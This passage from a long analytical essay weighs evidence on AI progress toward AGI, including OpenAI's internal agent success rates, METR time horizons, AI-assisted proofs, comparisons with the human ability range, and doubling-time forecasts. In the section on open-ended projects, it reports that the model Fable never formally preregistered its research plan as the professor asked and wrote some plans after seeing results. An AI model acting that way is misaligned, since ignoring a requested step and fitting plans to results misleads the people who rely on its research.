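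A second post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, followed in November. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of agents working on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Results varied widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the post.

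| Task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs and serves finished models | 25% |

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, used OpenAI's data to argue that benchmarks badly exaggerate what AI can do at work. By his calculation, agents succeed 80% of the time on OpenAI's internal tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. The figure is about nine minutes in a similar chart that Google published when it released Gemini 4 Argon, then its newest leading model. The corresponding estimates based on benchmarks are roughly nine hours (33 times OpenAI's figure) and six hours (41 times Google's).

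Naam estimates those nine and six hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, using a rule of thumb that five more points on the index double the 80% horizon. If the rule is off by one doubling for the latest models, the gap could be half or twice as large. If we instead use the 4 hours that METR measured for Mythos, an older model, the gap at OpenAI would be 15 times rather than 33.

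OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of Naam's figure. If tasks of two to four hours average about 2.8 hours, and tasks of four to eight hours about 5.7, the October rates fit METR's formula with β at about 0.66. The 50% horizon is then 2.2 hours and the 80% horizon about 16 minutes. The exact match with Naam is partly luck, because this curve is fitted to only two points and he adjusted his figure upwards, while this one is unadjusted. But 16 minutes is a plausible reading of OpenAI's data.

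The same fit shows that choosing an 80% success rate makes the gap look larger. If the working week in METR's November report is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, it is about 18 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. Success falls more gradually with task length in OpenAI's data than it did for Mythos on METR's tasks, so the two sources differ most at high success rates.

### Whose time, and which tasks

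A time horizon depends on who is timed doing the tasks. METR's times come from people who are skilled but new to the particular problem. According to *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a forum post, most were professional contractors with about five years' experience, and some had help from language models. Witkin calls them a very small, biased sample. An OpenAI researcher who has worked on the same code for years could be much faster. Naam accepts that the difference might be as much as tenfold, so a task that takes the researcher 16 minutes might take a contractor 160.

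| Experts' speed advantage | OpenAI gap at 80% | Google gap at 80% | OpenAI gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 times | 41 times | 18 times |
| 3 times | 11 times | 14 times | 6 times |
| 10 times | 3.3 times | 4.1 times | 1.8 times |

Naam replies that his gaps are larger than tenfold, so expert speed can't explain all of them. That is true, but it could explain most of them. The correction also assumes that the estimated times in the company data are experts' times, but OpenAI describes its measure only as the time a human would take. If the classifier estimated times for an ordinary programmer, the first row of the table is the right one. This uncertainty changes the result more than anything else in the comparison.

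Some requests are also ambiguous or impossible, and sometimes the agent's tools fail. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this, but an 80% horizon is very sensitive to the size of the allowance. If 10% of requests are impossible, an agent that succeeds at 80% of the possible ones succeeds at 72% of all requests. On the rough curve above, counting only possible requests would therefore raise the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 32. If 20% were impossible, an agent that never failed at a possible task would only just reach 80%. Ambiguity doesn't excuse every failure, though, since a good human assistant would ask what an unclear request meant.

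Staff also choose what to delegate, and their choices could bias the results in either direction. They may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Or they may learn what agents are good at and delegate more of that. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledged changes in delegation might account for part of the rise in success.

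The effect could be large. In a hypothetical case, agents do only two jobs, monitoring training runs with 79% success and writing code to serve models with 25% success. If monitoring rose from a fifth of the tasks to three-fifths, the overall success rate would climb from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's September post found that technical help and monitoring, both of which agents do well, had grown notably since January. But it also found that staff were delegating more long and high-level tasks, which would lower the rate, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell which effect was stronger.

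Naam's comparison shows that benchmark horizons don't transfer directly to daily work, even at a company whose staff know the models well. After allowing for experts' speed, a discount of anywhere from about 3 to 33 is defensible at 80% success, so the comparison doesn't establish that the discount is 33.

### Useful before it is reliable

An agent that often fails can still save time if a person can check its work quickly. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, an agent succeeds at it 46% of the time, and checking the result takes 18 minutes. The researcher always spends the 18 minutes, and does the task by hand in the 54% of cases where the agent fails. That averages 115 minutes instead of 180, which is about 1.6 times as fast. If checking took 90 minutes, the average would be 187 minutes, longer than doing the task by hand. Delegation saves time when checking time, as a fraction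 of the time needed to do the task by hand, is lower than the agent's success rate.

Checking an agent's work can be slow. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct, and that agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments. Even so, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said in an internal poll that they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. They build the models, so they aren't a neutral sample, but they also know the failures better than most users.

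People still supplied most of the ideas. Infobae reports that when OpenAI's researchers named central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited all of them to people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights.

Another METR study in November suggests that this kind of help can speed up AI progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had been improving at about twice the earlier rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Anthropic had METR redact some of the main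 evidence, including the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't settle how much of the acceleration came from AI.

### A contest priced in dollars

METR has also compared AI with people by cost. Volunteers in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains how METR used the contest to calculate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it.

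METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six models then tried to improve on the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 each for computation and running costs. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

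METR estimates that $10,000 of human work would produce a gain of about 4%, so the best model achieved well under half the human gain with the same maximum budget. The contest is a better test of original work than most benchmarks, because nobody knew the next improvement in advance. However, the human cost is a rough estimate, and Astra did not take part. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle be added to the project, though many were not very original. The contest also measures progress by time, so even this test falls in the area where AI training works best.

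### Open-ended projects

Nobody can judge a business plan or a literature course by timing it. In November 2026, before the public launch of Claude Fable 5.2, then Anthropic's newest model, a professor of entrepreneurship gave it several such projects. One was to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and need only 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about public works projects before they went out to tender. To produce sample issues, it read the public agendas of 201 local governments.

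The professor would have been impressed to get this from a team of business students after a full term. But he stopped the project before the service opened, so the trial tested planning and preparation, not whether Fable could run a business.

He also asked Fable for original research. It found that company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when Britain raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records didn't show a comparable change in business activity, which suggests that many of the extra companies did little. The professor spent less than an hour on the paper and rated it above what he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. But it was 182 pages long, because Fable had answered every criticism with more analysis and cut nothing. He had also asked Fable to formally register its plan in advance, but it never did,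 and it wrote some of its plans after seeing earlier results.

A third project was to recreate a demanding university literature course. The first version was accurate but dull, and the second was childish. Fable corrected such faults in minutes, but he had to point them out first.

The professor concluded that Fable was almost an AGI by a definition close to the computer-work standard described earlier. We can't estimate a success rate from the trials, because one person chose the tasks and judged the results, and no human had checked the research paper in full. The trials do show what goes wrong when no automatic test exists. Fable did what looked like months of work but didn't detect that the result was too long or boring. METR's researchers found a similar weakness when they asked models to design evaluations.

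A newer model isn't always more useful, either. Mowshowitz thought GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in several ways, and mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5.

### Proofs that could not have leaked

The strongest evidence that AI solves problems nobody had solved before comes from mathematics. In September, OpenAI proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and a claim about an even more famous problem followed on 20 November. AI would not solve new problems if its progress consisted mainly of leaked answers and careful rehearsal.

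The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For numbers s with a real part above 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and mathematicians extend it to nearly all other complex numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. If it is true, it tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread.

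Inc. Russia reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof that he had produced with Claude. It contained more than 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. By 27 November, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had completed independent technical checks, and the proof had passed all the main ones. Mathematicians still had to make sense of the argument. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not recognised the problem as solved. Its rules require publication and a waiting period of at least two years, so the lack of recognition after a week is not evidence for or against the proof.

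A proof that Lean accepts can be wrong in only a few ways. The formal statement might not match the intended problem, someone might have added an unproved assumption, or the checking software might contain an error. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short enough for a person to inspect, and Lean can list the assumptions a proof relies on. A proof that passes these checks deserves much more confidence than an unreadable ordinary manuscript of the same length. Mathematicians may still learn little from it until someone extracts the main ideas from its 17 million lines.

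Results in physics are harder to verify because software that checks the mathematics can't show whether a theory describes nature. On 25 November, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran presented an 83-page paper, written with GPT-6 Astra, on a mathematical approach to quantum gravity. Nathaniel Craig had used the same model to propose a way of describing the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid of points in space and time. Both proposals need further work.

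Even a new proof may rely heavily on older work. Mowshowitz mentions a dispute over whether an OpenAI mathematics paper, which might contain new theory, should have cited earlier research. Nobody could have leaked the full answer to an unsolved problem, but the main idea might already have been in print. The mathematician Alpöge also produced the Riemann proof together with Claude, and nobody has shown how far Claude would have got alone.

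A system can solve a famous open problem and still be unreliable at office tasks that take half an hour, because only one attempt at a proof needs to succeed. Suppose an attempt at a difficult step works one time in a thousand. If the attempts are independent, 5,000 of them have more than a 99% chance of producing at least one success, and the proof checker Lean can identify it automatically. Business plans have no such checker, so someone would have to read 5,000 plans, nearly all of them bad, and might not recognise the good one.

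How much to discount a benchmark score depends on whether a computer can check the result. When it can, AI's best achievements now go beyond anything the tests contained, so its progress there is not mostly due to leaked answers. A high score is a much weaker guide to how a model will do at work when people have to judge the result.

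## Correct for the comparison with humans

Sceptics discount test scores, which lowers the estimate of how far AI has come. But people may overestimate how far it has left to go when they compare machines with themselves one skill at a time.

### Where a chimpanzee would score

A machine with the mind of a chimpanzee could not read, do sums or follow a written instruction. It would score close to zero on the Hendrycks test, and few experts would put it anywhere near 90% of the way to human intelligence. Yet life is at least 3.5 billion years old, and the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly 7 million years ago, about 99.8% of the way from the first cells to the present. If a chimpanzee is 10% of the way to human intelligence, the other 90% evolved in the last 0.2% of that time. Counting only from the first animals, about 600 million years ago, the split still came nearly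 99% of the way to the present. This comparison is one of Xu and Shulman's reasons for distrusting experts' percentages.

They add that more than 90% of the growth in brain size had also happened by then. This can be true only if they count growth in doublings, because a chimpanzee's brain has about a third of the volume of a person's. The result also depends on the method in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Alexander, 2017), which uses the encephalization quotient, a measure of brain size relative to body size. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and people 7.5, which puts the chimpanzee 29% of the way from mouse to human by subtraction and 59% by ratios. Both figures are far below the 99% for evolutionary time, so using evolutionary time gives an extreme version of the argument.

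Time is also a poor measure of difficulty, since most of those billions of years went into the evolution of cells, muscles and immune systems. And observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so the last step could have been very unlikely even though it happened on Earth. Xu and Shulman doubt that intelligence is much harder to evolve than Earth's history suggests, partly because similar abilities evolved in separate lineages.

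What changed in the last step to human intelligence matters more than how long that step took. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* that people differ from other animals through a general, quantitative increase in the capacity to process information and share it among memory, attention and learning. If so, increasing that capacity can improve many skills at once, which the counterpoint depends on. But they acknowledge that most theories propose some specific new capacity, and a machine without it might not gain it by growing larger.

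Culture complicates the comparison further. Much of the gap between a modern adult and a chimpanzee comes from knowledge that people have accumulated over hundreds of thousands of years. A person raised without language or teaching would not discover calculus. Language models acquired the written record of that culture at the start, so they may already have made the large jump that it gave humans. No animal combines so much knowledge with such a poor ability to learn from its own experience, as they do.

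The chimpanzee example shows that a machine could get a low rating and still be close to human level. But a machine that was never going to reach human level would also get a low rating, so the example doesn't show that the remaining distance is short.

### How wide the human range is

People tend to picture intelligence as a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, an ordinary person and Einstein roughly evenly spaced along it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argued that the ordinary person and Einstein belong at almost the same point, because human brains differ far less from one another than from the brains of other species. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar case. If they are right, a system that is still worse than the least able person may soon overtake the most able. In Alexander's example, an AI that reached mouse level in 2020 and chimpanzee level in 2030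 might match an ordinary person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

Alexander once thought the record of the board game Go supported this. In 1997 the best program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. In 2016 another program beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Alexander changed his mind after reading Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who had looked at longer records. AI Impacts later published them in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) and companion pages on Go, English draughts, StarCraft and ImageNet, an image-recognition test.

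| Task | Start | End | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Better than any human, 2006 | about 49 years |
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Better than any human, 1994 | about 38 years |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Better than any human, 2017 | over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | about 20 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

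Human skill at chess varies enormously. In the Elo rating system, a player with a 400-point lead should score ten points for every one the opponent scores. Beginners are rated about 800, and the highest human rating is 2,882. That gap of 2,082 points corresponds to an expected scoring ratio of about 160,000 to 1.

Programs kept improving at about the same rate after they reached the top of the human range. They gained about 43 rating points a year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 a year over the next 14 years. The comparison is rough, because the 1957 rating is uncertain and programs and people mostly play in separate pools. The steady climb counts against both a sudden leap from beginner to champion and the idea that progress naturally stalls at human level.

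Readers of Alexander's essay pointed out two weaknesses in this evidence. First, slow crossings of the human range may reflect an inefficient method. Older chess programs tried every sequence of moves up to a certain depth, and each extra move multiplied the work, so even exponential growth in computing power increased the depth only at a steady rate. The quick crossing on ImageNet, by contrast, came with the rise of deep neural networks. Second, people stage contests only where both sides have a chance. No one records how long machines took to cross the human range in multiplication, because calculators passed nearly everyone at once.

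Grace explains how human ability can vary so much when human brains are so similar. Harmful mutations may make a brain much worse, just as breaking a random part can do to a machine. We could then learn little from the spread among people about how hard it is to build a better mind. Alexander considers the stranger possibility that people are so far beyond other animals that the distance from an ordinary person to Einstein is as large as the distance from a mouse to an ordinary person. Machines would then take a long time to cross the human range. But evolution covered that distance quickly, which would suggest that intelligence is easy to increase once a basic design exists.

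### Language models in the human range

Language models crossed part of the range of human ability faster than chess programs did. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate from July 2025, Abram Demski says that GPT-1 wrote roughly like an elementary-school child in June 2018, GPT-4 like an undergraduate in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student in March 2024. That progress took less than six years. His opponent, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, calls the comparison "utterly wrong" because it fails on dimensions that matter. Demski largely agrees that it fails on those dimensions, and mentions that GPT-4 could do well on a university entrance test in mathematics while making mistakes in basic arithmetic.

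A model that learns by imitating people might also stop improving near human level, even though chess programs did not. Demski answers that developers have raised this limit twice. Plain imitation limits a model to the kind of text people write. Training on people's preferences limits it to what people can recognise as better, and most people can recognise a better essay than they can write. Training on automatically checked answers limits it only to what a computer can test, which in mathematics goes well beyond human ability. This account fits the fact that AI does better in mathematics than on business plans.

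Some people who used to believe in the narrow human range now think language models have refuted it. They divide intellectual work into producing ideas and judging them. Language models' ability to produce ideas went from well below human level to above it within a few years, much as Yudkowsky's picture predicts. But improving one ability brings diminishing returns if the other lags. According to a version of this view from early 2025, the best reasoning models could manage about four dependent steps, people could continue indefinitely, and AGI was probably more than ten years away.

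The estimate of four steps was a guess, and it now looks too low, since a week-long software project takes more than four. The division itself has held up better. It fits Fable's dull literature course and the evaluations that models designed for METR, where the models produced a lot of work but judged it poorly.

The narrow-range argument is therefore more plausible for a single ability than for a whole mind. A system with uneven abilities passes people at different times in different skills, so its average may stay within the human range for years even if it moves through that range quickly in each skill. We can't infer from a below-human average that the system is about to pass everyone, or that it has a long way to go in any particular skill.

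### One weak skill among ten

The same AI system can look nearly finished or nearly useless, depending on whether we measure its average skill or the share of jobs it completes. Suppose every job requires ten skills, and a system matches people at nine of them but succeeds at the tenth only 5% of the time. Its average score is 90.5%, but it finishes just 5% of jobs. If developers raise the tenth skill to 95%, the average rises nine points to 99.5%, and the system finishes 95% of jobs, 19 times as many.

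A sceptic can fairly say that the average of 90.5% is misleading because hardly anyone could use the system. Little was left to fix, so a supporter of the counterpoint can fairly say the same of the 5% of jobs finished, but neither number measures how hard the fix is.

The example changes a lot if more than one skill is weak. The table assumes that each weak skill starts at 5% and fails independently of the others.

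| Weak skills | Average score | Jobs finished | Jobs finished after developers raise one weak skill to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.5% | 5% | 95% |
| 2 | 81% | 0.25% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 71.5% | 0.01% | 0.24% |

If an AI system has three weak skills, a breakthrough in one of them still leaves more than 99% of jobs unfinished, and an employer might not notice it. The number of weak skills therefore matters more than the system's average skill level.

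Comparing skills one by one can also count a single gap several times. A system that forgets what it learned yesterday will lose marks for memory, managing a long project, getting to know a client and improving with practice. Better memory might fix most of these weaknesses.

How much it helps to fix one gap in a model's abilities depends on what other gaps remain, and developers may not find out until they have fixed it. The ARC-AGI-3 results are a small example. Memory was nearly the only thing Astra lacked on that test, but a similar memory fix left GPT-5.6 Sol far short of a full score, so Sol must have lacked something else too.

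### Matching people at AI research only

AI might not have to match people at everything before progress speeds up. Demski argues that a system good enough at AI research could help its developers find the missing abilities, and he doesn't think it would need much creativity to do so. He says a professor's plan for a cognitive architecture (a design for a whole mind) can take 30 years and several generations of graduate students to build. If AI could turn such plans into working programs with little labor, researchers could combine and test most of the good ideas already in the literature.

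Benson-Tilsen agrees that AI can speed up research but thinks it is unlikely to more than double the speed of the research that leads to AGI. He believes this research needs ideas of a kind that most researchers never have in their careers. He also believes that companies such as OpenAI are mostly working on something else, and that speeding up that other work would not bring AGI closer.

Demski replies that progress differs between fields. Several modest improvements can easily make an algorithm 10 or 100 times faster, and he sees no sign that language models have run out of such improvements. He concedes that if current models have no creativity at all, a wave of innovation led by AI may never begin.

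METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before fits Demski's view but doesn't contradict Benson-Tilsen's. Models could be improving faster at what developers already know how to train, while the ideas Benson-Tilsen considers essential remain as rare as ever.

### The tasks that hold up the rest

Economists have a correction in the opposite direction. In weakest-link models, tasks are complements, so doing one brilliantly cannot make up for leaving another undone. The best known is Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. It multiplies the quality of the tasks instead of adding it up, so if ten tasks each have a 95% chance of success, the whole product has about a 60% chance of working.

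The same reasoning applies to speed. If AI takes over a share a of the working time and does that part k times as fast, and people do the rest at their old pace, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

| Share of the work AI takes over | Speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times | 10 times |
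| 99% | 50 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 100 times | unlimited |

An AI that does 80% of a researcher's work can't make research more than five times as fast, no matter how fast it works. In AI research, the remaining 20% might include choosing what to study, waiting for experiments to run and deciding whether the results mean anything. This limit weakens Demski's argument but doesn't defeat it, since even a fivefold speed-up would be enormous.

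The lower rows partly support the counterpoint. If an AI is 100 times as fast, going from 99% to 100% of the work doubles its output, so most of the economic effect can arrive at the very end. A small effect today is therefore weak evidence that much of the distance remains.

The formula also assumes that the job stays the same, but employers reorganise work around what machines do badly, as supermarkets did by installing self-service tills and leaving customers to find and scan their own goods. Money and talent also move towards a bottleneck, but only once people have identified it, and Steve Newman, a software engineer, expects to keep finding bottlenecks that nobody had identified.

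### A finish line that recedes

Newman, in *The AI Progress Paradox*, argues that people discover the full size of some problems only as they solve parts of them. Engineers couldn't learn how a driverless car copes with windblown rubbish until it could stay in its lane, and it couldn't meet many fire engines until it coped with rubbish. When he wrote the essay, in about 2023, sixteen years had passed since the promising race that set off the industry, and driverless cars had covered millions of miles. But they were still blundering into emergency scenes, pranksters were disabling them by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, and one had driven into wet concrete.

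Newman thinks general intelligence is a problem of this kind. Researchers once assumed that a machine would have to think to play chess. Then they built a program that played well by searching through moves, and learned that chess didn't require general thinking. In his view, people discover what the goal is by reaching what they had mistaken for it, though this can look like moving the goalposts.

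A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose researchers know of N unsolved problems, and each one they solve reveals r new ones on average. The total number to solve is then

N / (1 − r)

Suppose there are ten known problems, and solving each one reveals r new ones on average. The total to solve is then 10 if r is 0, 20 if r is 0.5 and 100 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the work never ends. Two people who agree on the known problems can therefore still disagree tenfold about the distance left.

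Newman's own predictions have a mixed record. He observed that AI had until then succeeded only at tasks a person could do in a few minutes, without background knowledge or revision. He compared these successes to a tennis player's titles, which don't show whether the player can win the Tour de France. Since then, agents that work for days have succeeded at longer tasks. Driverless taxis have carried paying passengers in several American cities. But he also doubted that adding neurons and data would give a language model long-term memory, and GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage supports that doubt so far.

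Demski worries that people will keep redefining "creative" as whatever machines can't yet do, so that no result could ever count against them. The best protection is to name a test before a machine passes it. Someone who has done that must give a reason for later rejecting the result, and other people can judge whether the reason would have made sense beforehand.

### Counting the missing insights

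Critics of short forecasts often list the research problems that stand between current AI and AGI. One typical list has six items.

| Problem | What a solution would allow | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical planning | Dividing a job into stages, and stages into steps | Agents finish some week-long software tasks; V-JEPA 2's robot arm needed people to divide the job |
| Continual learning | Keeping new knowledge after training ends | GPT-5 scored zero, and no newer official score exists |
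| Learning from video | Understanding the physical world by watching it | Robots move single objects unreliably |
| Data efficiency | Learning from a few examples | Small models can match GPT-2 on a human-sized amount of text |
| Generalisation | Coping with situations that training did not cover | Astra matched people in unfamiliar grid games |
| Reliability | Being right nearly every time | OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of tasks of two to four hours |

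Evidence now indicates that language models have made progress on at least some of these problems, contrary to the claim that often accompanies such lists, but nobody has fully solved one yet.

AI systems can need far more data than people do to learn a skill. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top level in StarCraft II, first studied 971,000 games between people. At ten minutes a game, that is 18.5 years of continuous play. It then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Demski cites the BabyLM Challenge as a sign that the gap can close. Its entrants train language models on about as much language as a person learns from, and some have reached the level of GPT-2. Benson-Tilsen answers that GPT-2 is much worse than current models. Demski attributes that to the entrants' small budgets, which is plausible, but the results don't show that a larger budget would be enough.

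The six gaps on the list may also overlap. A system that kept learning after training might need fewer examples and generalise better, so a single discovery could close three of them. Reliability, though, might depend on many small improvements.

People who agree that something is missing can still disagree about how much. Thane Ruthenis is very sceptical of current methods, but his *A Bear Case*, from March 2025, estimates that only a few insights are still needed and that finding them will take 5 to 15 years. He expected training on checkable tasks to carry over poorly to other work, which is roughly what METR and OpenAI later found. He also expected models not to innovate on their own, but wrote that if AI solved mathematics, his other predictions might no longer hold. The proofs of autumn 2026 fall short of solving mathematics, but they are a reason to take that exception seriously.

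Even if researchers agreed on how many insights AGI still requires, they couldn't predict when it will arrive, because nobody knows how long an insight takes. The transformer was invented in 2017, 61 years after AI was founded as a field in 1956. But for most of that time, computers were too slow to make a transformer useful, and it was invented soon after they became fast enough.

### One gap or many

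An onlooker to the debate between Demski and Benson-Tilsen compared Demski's position to whack-a-mole. Demski suggests a repair whenever someone names a failing of language models, but the onlooker argued that after enough rounds he should expect further failings that nobody has named. Demski replies that developers can keep making repairs, because a failed attempt to make a model more capable wastes only time and money, while a missed problem in the safety of a superintelligent system could be fatal.

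Benson-Tilsen suspects a deeper problem than a series of small failings. He thinks children largely work out for themselves what a chair is and then attach the word, while a language model gets both the concept and the word from human writing. He thinks people who ask about AGI are asking about this ability to form ideas independently, and that it probably depends on several algorithmic ideas nobody has found yet. He attributes the recent gains to models absorbing human knowledge, and developers can't repeat the gain from first using that source.

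If one gap causes many weaknesses, closing it should improve skills that developers did not train, all at about the same time. If there are many separate gaps, closing each one should improve the targeted skill and little else.

The evidence so far favors several gaps rather than one. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, seven of the ten abilities in the Hendrycks table improved and three stayed the same. Developers had worked on some of the seven directly, for instance by adding sight and hearing. Astra's large improvement with better memory looks more like evidence of a single gap, but it was only on one kind of game. A more informative experiment would give a strong model lasting memory, change nothing else, and see which jobs it could then finish. If it still judged its own work poorly, memory and judgment would be separate problems.

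Passing more tests doesn't settle the question. When a model does something surprising, people conclude that the model is more intelligent than they thought. They should also consider that the task needed less intelligence than they thought, a step Benson-Tilsen calls the "missing update". Demski agrees, and says he expected fluent conversation to come with much more understanding than it did.

Benson-Tilsen therefore named some things that he thought language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years:

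- come up, on their own, with many mathematical concepts as interesting to mathematicians as the ones people invent;
- do insightful science on their own;
- match the models of the time with 300 times less training data (he later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times).

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 come closest to meeting the first two, but they don't clearly meet either because Claude did not work alone on the Riemann proof. If mathematicians find new concepts in the proof and start applying them elsewhere, Benson-Tilsen's case will be much weaker. A single training run could settle the prediction about data, provided a larger model did not generate the smaller dataset.

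By the end of the debate, Demski had lowered his probability that AI would begin to improve itself explosively before 2030 from about 50% to about 30%. AI companies had found a major new way of training language models about every two years, so he expected people to make only one or two more such discoveries before AI would have to speed up the research itself. He was no longer sure that one or two would be enough.

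## Turn the distance into time and check past forecasts

A large gap can close quickly and a small one can last for years, because the time depends on how fast AI improves as well as on how far it has to go. Time horizons have grown by repeated doubling, so the useful measure of a gap is the number of doublings it takes to close. If the gap is G-fold and the horizon doubles every d months, then

months to close the gap = d × log₂(G)

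Naam's 33-fold gap between what benchmarks imply and what OpenAI's staff get from agents at work is about five doublings. The table also shows a 100-fold gap, and Naam's gap after a tenfold allowance for experts' speed.

| Gap | Doublings | One doubling every 4 months | Every 8 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 1.7 | 7 months | 14 months | 41 months |
| 33-fold | 5.0 | 20 months | 40 months | 121 months |
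| 100-fold | 6.6 | 27 months | 53 months | 159 months |

Closing a 3.3-fold gap at the slowest of these rates takes longer than closing a 100-fold gap at the fastest. If performance at work stays flat, no gap ever closes.

The 20 months are the time until agents can do at work what they can already do on tests, not the time until AGI. An AGI forecast needs a target, such as an agent that completes a month of skilled work (about 167 hours) 80% of the time. Reaching that target from 16 minutes takes nine more doublings, which would last until late 2029 at four months each and until the end of 2032 at eight.

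Even that agent might not be AGI. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (Second Thoughts, 2025) argues that METR's trend is little help in predicting when AI could replace most workers, although many readers took it to mean that this would be possible within five years. By 2018, language models had beaten people on a test of reading comprehension but were still useless for most tasks.

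### How fast task lengths are growing

METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. It suspected that they had doubled every three to five months since 2024, but had only six data points. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reports that the January 2026 revision confirmed the faster pace. METR's new estimate of the doubling time was 89 days for models released since 2024 and 131 days for those released since 2023.

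Combined benchmark scores point to a similar rate. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. By the rule of thumb that five points double the 80% horizon, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months at the first rate and every 3.7 months at the second. These results don't independently confirm METR's figure, because the rule comes from models in METR's sample.

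All of these rates describe tests. For work inside OpenAI, Naam finds that the 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's published success rates for March and October allow a rough check with METR's formula:

| | March | October | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

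The same seven months of data therefore suggest that agents at work would reach today's benchmark level in less than two years at 50% success, but in about eight years at 80%. Agents improved greatly on long tasks, which they had nearly always failed, while the fitted curve implies that they improved little on short ones. Some failures on short tasks may come from unclear requests or broken tools, and a better model would not prevent all of those.

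The 19-month estimate is sensitive to small changes in the data, though, because OpenAI's two figures cover tasks of two to eight hours and the 80% horizon lies far below that range. If agents had succeeded at 33% of the longest tasks in October instead of 35%, the fitted 80% horizon would be 24 minutes and its doubling time under eight months, so a slightly worse result would look like much faster progress. Naam used a more detailed monthly series, so his finding has more data behind it than this check. But the mix of tasks that staff delegated also changed, and neither calculation can correct for that.

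### Faster progress at Anthropic

Doubling times may be getting shorter. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If agents' performance at work also improved 1.9 times as fast, the 20 months in the table would shrink to about 10.5.

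Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before without using AI, compared with about 1.9 times now.

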